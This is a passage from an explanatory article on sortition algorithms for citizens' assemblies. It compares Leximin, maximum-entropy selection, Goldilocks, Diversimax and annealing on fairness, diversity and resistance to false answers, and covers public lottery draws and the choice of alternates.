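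Leximin raised the chances of many volunteers. In the median pool, 46 per cent had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under Leximin. Flanigan and colleagues also compared Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same chance. The difference was negligible in the MASS LBP pool, but in the other pools Leximin lowered the coefficient by 5 to 16 percentage points, with a median of 12.

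The researchers chose Legacy for comparison because it was widely used and was the only older algorithm they found with a complete official implementation. Several of the ten pools came from organisations that had their own selection methods, so the figures for those pools show the chances volunteers would have had under Legacy rather than their actual chances. The figure for Climate Assembly UK does describe the real draw, because its organisers used the Sortition Foundation's greedy algorithm, according to Scientific American.

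De Azevedo and Gölz repeated the comparison in 2026 on 47 pools. The lowest chance averaged 8.0 per cent under Leximin and 2.1 per cent under Legacy, with medians of 5.2 and 0.1 per cent. The average Gini coefficient was 0.441 under Leximin and 0.505 under Legacy, a smaller gain in overall equality than the first ten pools suggested. The comparison covered only pools on which every algorithm finished in the time allowed. This left out many pools with eight or more features, where the gap may be wider.

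Leximin does less well at limiting the highest chances. In the 2026 comparison, the most favoured volunteer had an average chance of 97.5 per cent under Leximin and 87.6 per cent under Legacy. Some very high chances are unavoidable. If a quota requires two people from a group and only two volunteer, both are certain of a seat under any algorithm. But Leximin gives priority to raising the lowest chances, so it will make one person's seat nearly certain if that slightly improves the chance of the person least likely to be chosen.

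Whether that is a good trade depends on why equality matters. An organiser worried about excluding some kinds of people will want to raise the lowest chances, while one worried that volunteers will envy a person with a near-certain seat, or that someone will bribe that person before the draw, will want to limit the highest. The 2021 paper's method can also serve other goals, such as minimising the Gini coefficient or maximising the product of everyone's chances. Goldilocks, a later algorithm from *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, limits both extremes, partly because Leximin gives some volunteers a strong incentive to lie about their features. On the 47 pools, however, its average lowest and highest chances, 7.7 and 95.8 per cent, were close to Leximin's.

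Flanigan and colleagues also checked whether fairer chances improved the representation of combined groups, such as young women. They could do this only for Climate Assembly UK's pool, because they needed a national survey that recorded the same features. For groups defined by two features, a group's average share of seats typically differed from its share of the population by about 3.7 percentage points under either algorithm, and a few groups were off by more than 15. Both algorithms tended to combine features as if they were unrelated. If one feature's quota was 30 per cent of seats and another's was 20 per cent, people with both got about 6 per cent, even if the features often occurred together in the population. Leximin gives individual volunteers more equal chances than Legacy, but organisers who care about a combined group still need to set a quota for it.

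### Use in practice

The Sortition Foundation was the first to adopt Leximin. According to Scientific American, the foundation used it to select panels including Scotland's climate assembly, a jury on assisted dying in Jersey and an advisory group on health data for the National Health Service. By 2021, organisations in the United States, Denmark, Germany and Belgium were also using the algorithm.

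Some organisers use Leximin through Panelot (short for "panel selection by lot"), a free website where they can run a selection without installing anything. Gölz and Gili Rusak, then a doctoral student, led its development, and *Panelot is online* (Procaccia, 2021) announced it as a not-for-profit service on 4 June that year. People Powered's *Panelot random selection algorithm* credits the website with more than 40 assemblies, but this probably includes panels that the Sortition Foundation had selected with Leximin before the website opened.

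Not every tool searches for better panels. The *Stratified Random Selection Tool* from newDemocracy, an Australian foundation that runs assemblies, offers two methods. "Simple" generates valid panels and picks one at random, and the tool warns that this favours people who are on more of them. "Maximin" generates panels and then chooses their probabilities so that the lowest chance is as high as possible. If it works as described, it finds the fairest lottery over the panels it generated, but a fairer one may exist that uses other panels. In the seven-person example, if the tool didn't generate the panel of Fay and Gus, they would both have no chance, whatever probabilities it gave the other panels.

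### Fair to volunteers or fair to everyone

Leximin is fair to the volunteers in one pool, but it does not aim to give everyone in the population the same overall chance of joining the panel. If two people have identical recorded features but one is twice as likely to volunteer, Leximin treats them identically once they are in the pool, so the more willing person is twice as likely to end up on the panel. The correction by 1/q is meant to remove that difference where the relevant features are known.

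Flanigan and colleagues give practical reasons for the narrower goal. An end-to-end probability makes sense only if we assume that each person has some probability of volunteering. Organisers would have to estimate those probabilities, and an error could greatly change someone's chance of a seat. In the 2023 brief, they also argue from principle that if everyone had an equal opportunity to join the pool, and every pool member had the same chance of a seat, everyone would have an equal opportunity to take part. As before, this is convincing only if people are free to accept an invitation.

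Any fairness to the wider population comes mainly from the quotas. In the earlier example, 300 of 5,000 graduates and 100 of 5,000 non-graduates volunteered for 40 seats. Without quotas, Leximin would give the same chances as the plain draw, which favoured graduates three to one. A quota of exactly 20 seats for each group would remove that advantage.

Suppose the organisers instead allow each group between 18 and 22 seats. Graduates have the lowest chances in the pool, so Leximin gives them as many seats as it can, and every panel has 22 graduates and 18 non-graduates. A graduate who receives a letter then has a 0.44 per cent chance of serving, compared with 0.36 per cent for a non-graduate. Leximin has used the leeway in the quotas to equalise chances within the pool, which favours the group that was already more likely to volunteer.

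Narrow quotas limit this effect, but they also leave fewer valid panels. The 2023 brief suggests keeping the wider range and adding a condition that non-graduates hold 20 seats on average across the lottery, while individual panels could have from 18 to 22 non-graduates. Flanigan and colleagues expected their method could be extended to do this.

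## Drawing the panel as randomly as the quotas allow

Leximin fixes each volunteer's chance of a seat but not who serves with whom. Many lotteries can give the same individual chances, and Leximin uses whichever one its software finds. De Azevedo and Gölz consider this a weakness because that lottery chooses among only a few of the valid panels.

Suppose 200 women and 200 men volunteer for a panel of 20 women and 20 men. An organiser could sort them into ten fixed panels and pick one at random. Everyone would have a 10 per cent chance, but each volunteer could serve only with the same 39 people. Drawing 20 women's names from one hat and 20 men's names from another also gives everyone a 10 per cent chance, and allows about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ different panels. Leximin ranks the two lotteries equally because they give everyone the same chance.

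The same thing happened on a small scale in the seven-person pool, where a panel of two needed one woman, one man and exactly one person with a degree. Leximin's lottery used five of the seven valid panels, so Ada could serve only with Dan and Bea only with Eli. Neither the quotas nor fairness required these pairings, and starting from different panels could have paired Ada with Eli and Bea with Dan instead.

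### Giving every valid panel the same chance

De Azevedo and Gölz's alternative, maximum-entropy selection, makes every valid panel equally likely. It is equivalent to drawing k people at random from the pool, checking whether they meet the quotas, and, if they don't, putting everyone back and trying again. In the seven-person pool, seven of the 21 possible pairs are valid, so this takes three tries on average, and each valid pair has a 1/7 chance of being selected.

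Entropy measures how unpredictable a lottery is. If p is the probability of a panel, then

entropy = − (the sum of p × log₂ p over all valid panels)

Entropy, measured in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which panel was drawn. It is highest when all seven panels are equally likely, at log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. Leximin's lottery has an entropy of 2.25 bits.

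One argument for maximising entropy, made by the physicist E. T. Jaynes in 1957, is that someone who knows only certain constraints should use the most random distribution that satisfies them, because any other distribution builds in an assumption without evidence. Another is that only one lottery has the highest entropy once the quotas are set, so the organiser and the software have no further choice to make. This fits Stone and Dowlen's view that the point of a lottery is to keep reasons out. De Azevedo and Gölz also found the method easy to explain to practitioners and politicians. With a single feature and exact quotas, it is the same as drawing from a separate hat for each group.

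The drawback of giving every valid panel the same chance is that some volunteers are more likely to be chosen than others. A volunteer's chance is proportional to the number of valid panels that include them. Dan and Eli are each on three of the seven, so their chances rise from 3/8 to 3/7. Fay and Gus can serve only with each other and are on just one panel, so their chances fall from 1/4 to 1/7.

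This gap can be much wider in a larger pool. If 30 women with degrees and 20 men without degrees volunteered alongside Fay and Gus, there would be 601 valid pairs. Fay's chance would be 1 in 601, compared with 1 in 31 under Leximin. She could reasonably object that people, not panels, have a claim to equal treatment.

### Counting panels instead of checking them

Flanigan and colleagues described the draw-and-check procedure in 2021 but left open whether anyone could make it fast enough to use. Followed literally, it would practically never finish, because a plain draw almost never meets the quotas. In a plain draw from Climate Assembly UK's pool, the chance of seating 32 or fewer people with the highest level of education (close to their proportional share) is less than one in a trillion, and education was only one of seven features.

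De Azevedo and Gölz's algorithm instead goes through the pool one person at a time and seats each with the right probability, which it works out from the number of valid panels still possible. Ada is on two of the seven valid panels, so her chance of a seat is 2/7. If she gets one, either Dan or Eli can complete the panel, each with a chance of 1/2, so the panel of Ada and Dan has probability 2/7 × 1/2 = 1/7. If Ada doesn't get a seat, five valid panels remain. Bea is on two of them, so her chance is now 2/5. Continuing in this way gives every panel a probability of 1/7 without wasting any draws.

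The counts come from a rule that the algorithm applies from the end of the list backwards:

ways to complete the panel from person i onwards = ways if i joins + ways if i does not join

The algorithm only needs to track how many members of a half-built panel have each feature, not who they are, because half-built panels with the same totals can be completed in the same ways. It can therefore store the answer for each combination of totals and reuse it, a technique called dynamic programming. Even so, a panel of about 30 with 20 quotas could have around 3 × 10²⁹ combinations of totals.

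Several shortcuts make the task manageable. The algorithm processes volunteers with identical features together. It can also sort the pool by region and stop tracking a region's total after the last volunteer who lives there. Finally, it starts with a few features and adds the others one at a time, discarding any partial panel that cannot meet the quotas considered so far, because adding more quotas cannot make it workable.

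In many pools the algorithm still can't include every quota in the count. It gives priority to the quotas that random panels rarely meet, then draws panels that meet the counted quotas and rejects any that fail the others. The final draw is still exactly uniform, because all panels that meet the counted quotas are equally likely to be drawn and rejecting some of them doesn't favour any of the rest.

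De Azevedo and Gölz tried maximum-entropy selection on 86 real pools, usually with a limit of 20 minutes, and it produced a panel for 78 of them. The eight pools where it failed all had at least eight features, and six of them were for panels of 82 people. Leximin finished on 84 pools within 15 minutes. For Climate Assembly UK, the counting step of maximum-entropy selection took about ten minutes and drawing one panel took another six, on a cloud computer that used up to 50 gigabytes of memory. A Canadian pool of 70 people took two seconds on a laptop.

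### Keeping Leximin's chances

A variant of the algorithm takes a target chance of selection for each volunteer and looks for the most random lottery that achieves those targets. If the targets come from Leximin, nobody's chance has to fall. The table compares the three lotteries for the seven-person pool.

| Panel | Leximin | Maximum entropy | Maximum entropy with Leximin's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
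| Ada and Dan | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| Ada and Eli | 0 | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| Bea and Dan | 0 | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| Bea and Eli | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| Cat and Dan | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| Cat and Eli | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/8 |
| Fay and Gus | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| *Lowest individual chance* | 1/4 | 1/7 | 1/4 |
| *Entropy in bits* | 2.25 | 2.81 | 2.75 |

The last lottery gives each volunteer the same chance of selection as Leximin does, but it can pick any of the seven panels and is almost as random as the uniform draw.

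The variant gives each volunteer a weight and makes a panel's probability proportional to the product of its members' weights. In this pool, it is enough to give Fay a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1. An organiser could do this by hand, with two slips for Fay and one for everyone else. They would draw a slip, put it back and draw again, starting over if the same person came up twice or the pair didn't meet the quotas. Fay and Gus would come up together twice as often as any other valid pair.

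For a real pool, the algorithm has to search for the weights. It starts with equal weights, draws many panels and compares each volunteer's selection rate with their target. It then raises the weights of people who appear too rarely, lowers those of people who appear too often, and repeats. In the example here, Fay and Gus would appear on about 14 per cent of panels in the first round, below their target of 25 per cent.

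De Azevedo and Gölz prove that the chances converge on the targets if some lottery can achieve them while giving every valid panel a positive probability. Their bound on the squared error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The variant produced lotteries for 48 of the 86 pools when given Leximin's targets. Some of those lotteries only partly reached their targets, because a run that was short of time counted as complete after two rounds.

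De Azevedo and Gölz warn against the seemingly simpler option of skipping Leximin and giving everyone the same target, k/n. When the quotas make equal chances impossible, the algorithm minimizes the total squared error, which often leaves many volunteers with no chance of selection.

### Fairness and diversity in real pools

On the 47 pools that all the algorithms could handle, the plain version of maximum-entropy selection was fairer to individuals than Legacy, the older greedy algorithm, but much less fair than Leximin.

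| | Legacy | Maximum entropy | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance, average across pools | 2.1% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| Lowest chance, median pool | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Highest chance, average across pools | 87.6% | 90.9% | 97.5% |
| Average Gini coefficient | 0.505 | 0.478 | 0.441 |

In half of these pools, at least one volunteer had about a 0.8 per cent chance or less of being chosen under maximum-entropy selection. An organiser who mainly wants to avoid shutting people out would therefore not choose the plain version of this method.

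The advantage of maximum-entropy selection is the mixture of people on the panel. De Azevedo and Gölz scored panels on how many different combinations of features they contained, with higher scores being better, for the 39 pools on which every method produced a lottery. Maximum-entropy selection averaged 0.914, Legacy 0.908 and Leximin 0.823. The variant with Leximin's targets scored 0.910, so fairness to individuals did not cause Leximin's lower score. De Azevedo and Gölz suspect the cause is the step that searches for new panels, which may tend to find ones with below-average diversity. Features were also more strongly correlated in Leximin's panels, so knowing a member's age, for example, revealed more about their education.

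A more varied panel can be less representative. If older people in a population tend to have fewer qualifications, a representative panel should show the same pattern. In Climate Assembly UK's pool, Flanigan and colleagues found that both Legacy and Leximin already tended to weaken such links. This is an improvement when the correlations are accidental, but it makes the panel less representative when they exist in the population.

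### Quotas that nobody set

Organisers can't set a quota on everything that matters, so de Azevedo and Gölz also tested how well each method represents a feature that has no quota. In each of 554 cases, they took a pool, deleted the quotas for one feature, ran the algorithm and calculated how often the panel still met the deleted quotas.

The seven-person pool shows why the method matters. Without the quota on degrees, any woman can serve with any man, and Leximin gives each of the four women a 1/4 chance and each of the three men a 1/3 chance. A lottery with exactly these chances could meet the degree quota in anything from 42 to 92 per cent of draws, depending on how often Fay serves with Gus. Maximum-entropy selection makes all 12 pairs equally likely, and seven of them meet the quota, so it is met in 58 per cent of draws.

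A short list of panels can do far worse in a larger pool. If none of the ten fixed panels in the earlier example has the right number of people under 30, no draw can meet a quota for that age group. In many of the 554 cases, Leximin's chance of meeting the deleted quotas was exactly zero. The maximum-entropy version of Leximin did better, which again suggests that the short list was the cause.

Maximum-entropy selection gives a volunteer some chance of being picked if any panel that includes them meets the quotas, but in some cases that chance was too small to show up in the samples. Leximin mostly did about as well as maximum-entropy selection where a plain random draw from the pool would often have met the quotas too. If volunteers are heavily skewed on a feature, spreading the draw over more panels won't correct the skew, so organisers who know the feature matters should set a quota on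 it.

### Choosing the most diverse panel

*Diversimax* (Matar, 2025) introduced an algorithm that optimises for diversity directly. It makes a table for every feature and for every combination of two or three features, then looks for a panel that meets the quotas and spreads its members as evenly as possible across the cells. With 40 seats, two sexes and four age bands, the ideal would be five people in each of the eight cells of the sex-by-age table. The algorithm adds up the differences from the ideal across all the tables and minimises the total.

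The ideal is an equal number of panel members in every cell, whatever each group's share of the population, although the quotas on single features limit how far the panel can depart from proportionality. Matar justifies this by assuming that the first member from an underrepresented group adds more to a discussion than the tenth from a well-represented one. That is plausible if the panel's purpose is to hear different experiences, but less so if its votes are meant to represent the public's.

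In data from assemblies in two Israeli cities, Ra'anana and Kfar Saba, Diversimax left fewer combinations empty than Leximin. Diversimax is designed to do this, so the result is little evidence of whether the discussions were better. Six assemblies used it in 2025. In a survey, participants named diversity as one of the most appealing aspects, and those who valued it tended to support the assembly's methods and outcomes more. The survey can't show that Diversimax increased that support, because there was no comparison panel chosen in another way.

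De Azevedo and Gölz point out that Diversimax returns a fixed panel, so once the pool is known, each volunteer's chance of selection is one or zero. If two volunteers have identical features and there is room for only one, the software's way of breaking ties decides between them. Organisers could toss a coin instead, but a person whose combination of features doesn't suit the best panel would still have no chance.

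Diversimax is still easy to obtain, because the software library *sortition algorithms* offers it alongside Leximin and Legacy. A code guide from the Sortition Foundation (2026) covers the same five methods, which do not include maximum-entropy selection.

### Getting close to exact targets

Gerwin, Szuca and colleagues (2025), in *Designing the Process of Random Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give priority to matching the population's proportions. They use simulated annealing, a search that starts broad and gradually narrows, to look for a panel with the smallest total squared deviation from the target for each group. People Powered's *Random selection tool* describes Sortition Magic, a free script for running this method.

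If no panel matches the targets exactly, the method returns one that comes close, whereas Leximin needs wider quotas before it can start. In Kraków, where 564 people volunteered for 60 seats, the deviations added up to 12 seats across all the groups. Panelot's suggested quotas led to the same total but with larger errors for some groups. When Gerwin and colleagues gave Panelot the ranges that annealing had found, its panels came just as close to the targets. Annealing's advantage there was a better way to relax the quotas, which organisers could use with any algorithm.

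In eight of ten real cases, annealing produced 10,000 different panels in 10,000 draws, while Panelot's Leximin never used more than 750 in any of the ten. However, annealing doesn't guarantee that panels are equally likely or that individuals have fair chances of selection. Leximin gave individuals more equal chances in nine of the ten cases, with a Gini coefficient up to 6.7 percentage points lower.

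Exact targets can almost entirely decide a draw, as they did in Lausanne. There were 55 volunteers for 20 seats, and annealing found only two panels that matched every target. Together they contained 21 people, so 19 volunteers were certain of a seat, two competed for the last one and 34 had no chance. When Gerwin and colleagues allowed total deviations of 6 to 12 seats, annealing found 9,986 different panels and everyone had some chance. No selection algorithm could have made the Lausanne draw much more random without relaxing the targets.

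### What should decide the choice

Flanigan and colleagues observe in their 2023 brief that every selection algorithm commits the organiser to some lottery over panels, intended or not. They advise organisers to rank their goals first and then pick the algorithm that fits them.

If the priority is to avoid leaving any volunteer with almost no chance of selection, Leximin is the safer choice. Its maximum-entropy version is better still if the computation can finish and the selection chances come close to their targets. Plain maximum-entropy selection suits organisers who care more about an explainable draw and about features they couldn't list, provided that nobody's chance becomes unacceptably small. Diversimax makes sense only if hearing from many combinations of people matters more than giving each volunteer a chance. Annealing is useful when the targets conflict, though an organiser who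 has promised the public firm quotas would have to announce any departure from them.

De Azevedo and Gölz have released their code and plan to add maximum-entropy selection to Panelot, with a chart of each volunteer's estimated chance of being selected. An organiser could use the chart to compare methods before the draw, but should first set a rule for choosing between them, because choosing after seeing whom each method favours would bring back the discretion that a lottery is meant to remove. For example, the rule could be to use maximum-entropy selection unless it gives someone a chance below 1 per cent, and to use Leximin if it does.

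## Protecting the draw against false answers, distrust and dropouts

Every selection algorithm relies on what volunteers write on the registration form. Organisers can check a volunteer's age against an identity card, but not whether they worry about climate change. A volunteer who badly wants a seat therefore has a reason to give whichever answer is scarce.

### Claiming a scarce feature

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real pool. A climate panel of ten reserves two seats for people who are less concerned about climate change. Of the 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. A concerned volunteer who answers honestly competes with 95 others for eight seats and has a chance of about 8 per cent. If she claims to be less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats, and her chance rises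 to 40 per cent. If she gets in, the panel has nine concerned members instead of eight.

No algorithm can prevent this, because any method that fills the quotas and treats people with the same answers alike will produce exactly these chances. Quotas correct for self-selection by giving better odds to people in groups with few volunteers, so people can improve their odds by falsely claiming to belong to one. The right lie is easy to find, since anyone can guess that unconcerned people rarely volunteer for a climate panel.

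Nobody seems to have measured how often people lie about themselves to get onto a panel. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* reports anecdotes from organisers that people who lie usually act alone, claim to belong to a more marginalised group, and choose a feature that is hard to check. Quotas on opinion are useful, but they are the easiest to exploit because opinions are hard to check.

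### Why Leximin makes it worse

Some algorithms, including leximin, let people gain more by lying than the quotas make unavoidable. Leximin does this because it raises the lowest chances of selection without limiting the highest.

Suppose a panel of ten must have exactly five people who are worried about climate change and exactly five who are interested in politics. Of 1,000 volunteers, 800 are both worried and interested, 100 are only worried and 100 are only interested. A panel that includes someone who is both can meet the quotas only if it also includes someone who is neither. No volunteer is neither, so the 800 have no chance of being selected.

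Hana, one of the 800, now claims to be neither. A valid panel can include either Hana and exactly one of the other 799, or none of the 800. The only way to raise the chances of the 799 is to seat Hana more often, so Leximin raises her chance from zero to 100 per cent. The panel then has six worried members instead of five.

Flanigan and colleagues use a pool of this kind to prove that one false answer can raise a person's chance of a seat from zero to certainty, however large the pool. They also prove that a group of liars can gain their side one extra seat per liar, up to almost half the panel. The same is true if the algorithm maximises the product of everyone's chances.

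The opposite approach is to make the highest chance of selection as low as possible. Under suitable conditions, the most a liar can gain then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the pool, and no algorithm can do better. But this approach does nothing to raise the lowest chances and often leaves many volunteers with no chance.

### How Goldilocks balances the two ends

Goldilocks looks for the lottery with the lowest score on a formula that penalises both extremes:

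score = highest chance ÷ (k/n) + γ × (k/n) ÷ lowest chance

The average chance is k/n, so the first term measures how far the luckiest volunteer is above the average, and the second measures how far the unluckiest is below it. The number γ sets the weight of the second term and is normally 1. In Hana's pool the average is 1 per cent. Goldilocks gives her about 28 times the average chance and each of the other 799 about a twenty-eighth of the average. The table compares Goldilocks with other goals, including maximum-entropy selection, which makes every valid panel equally likely.

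| Goal | Hana's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Chance of each of the other 799 | Hana's chance, 4,000 volunteers in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.13% | 100% |
| Maximum entropy | 68% | 0.09% | 34% |
| Goldilocks | 28% | 0.04% | 14% |
| Lowest possible maximum | 5% | 0.006% | 1.2% |

Each method that lowers Hana's chance of selection also lowers it for the honest people whose chances depend on hers. A larger pool reduces her advantage under every goal except Leximin.

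*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* proves that under Goldilocks, if c of n volunteers lie, none of the liars can raise their chance of selection by more than a constant times (√c)/n, and nobody's chance falls below a constant divided by n√c. Under Leximin, the gain can be of order c/n. If one volunteer in 20 lies, c/n stays at 1/20 as more people volunteer, while (√c)/n shrinks.

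The guarantee has two conditions. First, every honest volunteer must belong to at least one valid panel, which was true of all nine real pools in the study but not of Hana's. Second, every combination of features in the pool must have many members, which will rarely be true in practice because few volunteers match on every feature when there are many quotas.

The results on real pools are therefore more useful than the theorem. In seven of the nine pools, Goldilocks came within 10 per cent of both the best possible lowest chance and the best possible highest chance. In four of those seven, the quotas guaranteed someone a seat under any algorithm, so the highest chance could not be reduced. In the remaining five of the nine, Leximin's highest chance was between 1.11 and 3.5 times the best possible, while Goldilocks's was at most 1.38 times. Goldilocks's lowest chance was only slightly below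 Leximin's in most pools, but in two it was only about 70 per cent of Leximin's.

The study also tested a volunteer who claims the most under-represented value of every feature. In two of the three pools shown, this person gained far less under Goldilocks than under a method similar to Leximin that only maximises the lowest chance of selection. In the third, the quotas guaranteed someone a seat. When the researchers duplicated that pool to imitate a larger mailing, the gain fell under Goldilocks but not under the other method. Sending more letters may therefore protect a draw, but only if the algorithm uses the extra volunteers.

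### Lying under maximum-entropy selection

De Azevedo and Gölz proved in 2026 that maximum-entropy selection also limits a liar's gain to order k/n, the best possible rate as the pool grows. They assume that organisers could fill a valid panel using only common combinations of features, each shared by at least a fraction κ of the pool plus k more people. They also assume that liars make up less than a fraction κ of the pool.

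Hana's pool meets this assumption, but she still has a 68 per cent chance. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because her chance eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n and would be about 2 per cent with 100,000 volunteers. The proof only guarantees that a liar's chance is at most k/(βᵏn), where β is κ minus the fraction who lie. If a 40-seat panel needs at least two combinations of features, β is below a half, and this bound is above 100 per cent unless more than 40 trillion people volunteer. Real pools may be much safer than the bound suggests, but de Azevedo and Gölz's experiments measured fairness and diversity, not lying.

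### Drawing the panel in public

A volunteer who doesn't get a seat has to trust that the computer drew the panel fairly. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (2021), Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia wrote that a transparent draw should let observers understand each person's chance of being chosen and verify that the organisers use those chances, without having to think hard about probability.

A public lottery meets both requirements. The organisers generate 1,000 valid panels, some of which may be identical, and number them from 000 to 999. They publish the members of each panel under code numbers instead of names. A volunteer who finds her code on 26 panels knows that her chance of being selected is 2.6 per cent. Lottery machines then draw the three digits of the winning panel's number in front of an audience. Of By For, an American organisation, used this method for a panel in Michigan in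 2020.

Leximin gives panels different probabilities, so the organisers must convert these into whole numbers of entries on the list. In the lottery for the seven-person pool, the panels have probabilities of 1/4 and 1/8, which a list of eight can match exactly. On a list of ten, the panel of Fay and Gus should get 2.5 entries. If it gets three, their chance of selection is 30 per cent instead of 25.

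Flanigan and colleagues prove that, for panels of k seats, some list of m panels changes nobody's chance of selection by more than order k/m. For 40 seats and 1,000 panels, k/m is 4 percentage points, which could exceed a volunteer's entire chance. But in all 11 real pools they tested, they found lists that reproduced Leximin's chances almost exactly. Lists of 1,000 panels also preserved Goldilocks's highest and lowest chances.

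This rounding works only if the organisers can write the whole lottery down. Maximum-entropy selection spreads its probability over far too many panels for that, so de Azevedo and Gölz propose drawing m panels independently and publishing those. A volunteer's share of the list is then only an estimate of the intended chance. With probability at least 1 − δ, nobody's chance is off by more than

√((ln 2n + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m)

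For 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 panels, this error is about 2.5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence; with 1,000 panels, it is 7.8 points. Publishing 100 times as many panels cuts the error by a factor of 10 and k/m by a factor of 100.

The formula's error of 2.5 points allows for the unluckiest volunteer and for chances of any size. An error that large would be serious for someone with a 4 per cent chance, but the standard error for that chance is only about 0.2 points with 10,000 panels. Lengthening the list from 1,000 panels to 10,000 takes only one more lottery machine.

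The audience sees only the final draw, so an organiser could generate several lists of panels in private and publish the one it liked best. The machines would still draw fairly from that list. To prevent this, the organiser could publish the code and the coded pool data in advance, then roll dice in public to set the starting number for the software's random choices. Anyone could then rerun the program and check that it produces the same list.

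### Choosing alternates

Some members drop out before the first session or don't turn up. Assos and colleagues compared dropout rates across three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out more often. Dropouts can therefore undo some of the representativeness the quotas achieved.

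By then it is usually too late to recruit anyone new, so organisers line up alternates in advance. Some select an entire second panel and pay its members to attend the first day. A smaller group can be enough if it contains the right people. Suppose a 40-seat panel has ten members aged under 30, each with a 20 per cent chance of dropping out, and 30 older members, each with a 5 per cent chance. The organisers can afford four alternates.

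| Alternates | Average shortage of young members | Average shortage of older members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 young, 3 older | 1.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 young, 2 older | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 3 young, 1 older | 0.16 | 0.71 |

Choosing alternates in proportion to the panel gives the top row, which has the largest total shortage. The middle row has the smallest, but the bottom row is best on the measure Assos and colleagues use. They divide each shortage by the group's upper quota, so a missing young member counts three times as much as a missing older one.

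Real panels have too many overlapping features for a table like this. The researchers estimate each member's dropout probability with the same kind of model that Flanigan and colleagues used for volunteering. They then simulate 300 sets of dropouts, removing each member independently with that probability. Finally, they use integer programming to find the alternates that give the smallest average departure from the quotas, assuming that organisers make the best use of the alternates in each simulation.

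The data covered 25 panels, but most had recorded different features, so Assos and colleagues could train the model on only three American and four Canadian ones. They compared their method with a scaled-down second panel, with a simple rule that finds the closest match for each of the members most likely to leave, and with a version of their own optimisation that gave every member the same dropout probability.

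Assuming the estimated dropout probabilities were correct, the method for choosing alternates did best in all three American assemblies. With half as many alternates as panel members, it did as well as picking replacements from the whole pool after seeing who had left. If its estimates were that accurate, an organisation that now recruits a full second panel could halve its number of alternates.

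The researchers ran a harder test using the actual dropouts. For each American assembly, they trained the model on the other two and checked how well the alternates would have replaced the people who really left. No method did best in all three, although the second panel and the matching rule usually did worst. The full method did best in one assembly. In the other two, the version with equal probabilities did better, and the model's predictions didn't match the rates at which people left. One of those two assemblies had only one dropout, so this is weak evidence either way, but it supports the optimisation more than the predictions.

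### When the predictions are wrong

Errors in these dropout estimates matter less than errors in estimating who volunteers, because they affect only the replacements rather than the whole panel. They can still lead organisers to choose the wrong replacements. Assos and colleagues prove that the extra departure from the quotas, added up over all groups, is at most about twice the largest error in any dropout probability, multiplied by the number of groups with a quota. With 25 groups and errors of up to 10 percentage points, this limit is about 5, equivalent to losing five entire groups.

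Their simulations, which added random errors to the predicted dropout probabilities and chose six alternates, were more encouraging. In one American assembly, the errors had to reach about 40 percentage points before ignoring the predictions was better than using them. In another, they had to reach more than 60. But random errors partly cancel out, so a model that underestimates dropout among all young members would probably do more damage than this test suggests.

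Organisers should use a measure of success that counts how far the final panel misses its quotas. If the algorithm counts only whether the panel meets every quota, a tiny error in the estimates can make it choose alternates who are almost useless.

The algorithm picks the best set of alternates without any randomness, so some volunteers are certain to become alternates and others have no chance, a problem that the lottery was meant to solve. Volunteers who can guess which features the algorithm selects for also have another reason to lie about their own.

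### Building a panel that can lose members

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (November 2025) instead chooses the original panel to withstand dropouts, for example by giving extra seats to groups whose members tend to leave. It drops the assumption that members leave independently, since a storm or an email that goes to spam can remove many at once.

The organisers supply estimated dropout probabilities and say how far wrong each might be. They also set a lowest and a highest chance of selection, α and β. The algorithm treats the task as a game between two sides. The first proposes a panel in which each volunteer holds a fraction of a seat between α and β. The second finds the most damaging pattern of dropouts that the stated errors allow, including people leaving together. The first then adjusts the fractions, and the two repeat this many times. The average of the proposals approaches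 the best possible defence against such dropouts. A final random step gives each volunteer a whole seat with a probability equal to their fraction.

This restores some of the lottery's fairness. In the study's tests on real data, the earlier optimisation often gave volunteers a 100 per cent chance of being chosen, whereas the new method keeps everyone's chance between the two limits. However, as the limits tightened, the remaining panel's departure from its targets grew roughly in proportion.

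In the tests, overestimating the errors usually did more harm than underestimating them. This suggests that an organiser with good records should allow only for errors as large as those in past predictions, rather than assume very large errors to be safe.

### Representing small groups over several panels

A permanent assembly replaces its members regularly, so a group that is too small for a seat on one panel can have one on a later panel. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (February 2026) gives the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter and two others an eighth each. On a panel of four, the largest group gets two seats and the next gets one. The two smallest are each due half a seat, so they take turns holding the fourth seat.

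Ideally, each panel would represent every group large enough to deserve a seat, and the panels chosen so far would together represent the population as well as one large panel could. Everyone would have the same chance of serving at some point. The method measures representation by similarity, as Fair Greedy Capture does.

For panels of equal size, organisers can select the members for the whole series at once and then divide them into representative panels. Each panel and the completed series are then within a constant factor of ideal representation, but the series may be unbalanced partway through. The paper gives an algorithm for keeping the series balanced after every panel, but its guarantee weakens about fourfold with each panel. After ten panels the factor is around a million, which is too large to be useful. If organisers require only the running total to be representative, not each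 panel, the factor stays constant.

That relaxation is risky when each panel makes its own recommendations. If this year's panel is discussing farm subsidies, a small farming community gains little from a seat on next year's housing panel. Like Fair Greedy Capture, the method assumes everyone drawn will serve.

### Records to ask for

Outsiders can check a selection only if the organisers keep records and release them, and several assemblies in Gąsiorowska's comparison disclosed too little. Someone who wants to check a panel should ask for:

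- the definition of the population, the list or method that the organisers used to reach it, and the number of invitations by area
- the exact registration questions, and which answers the organisers checked
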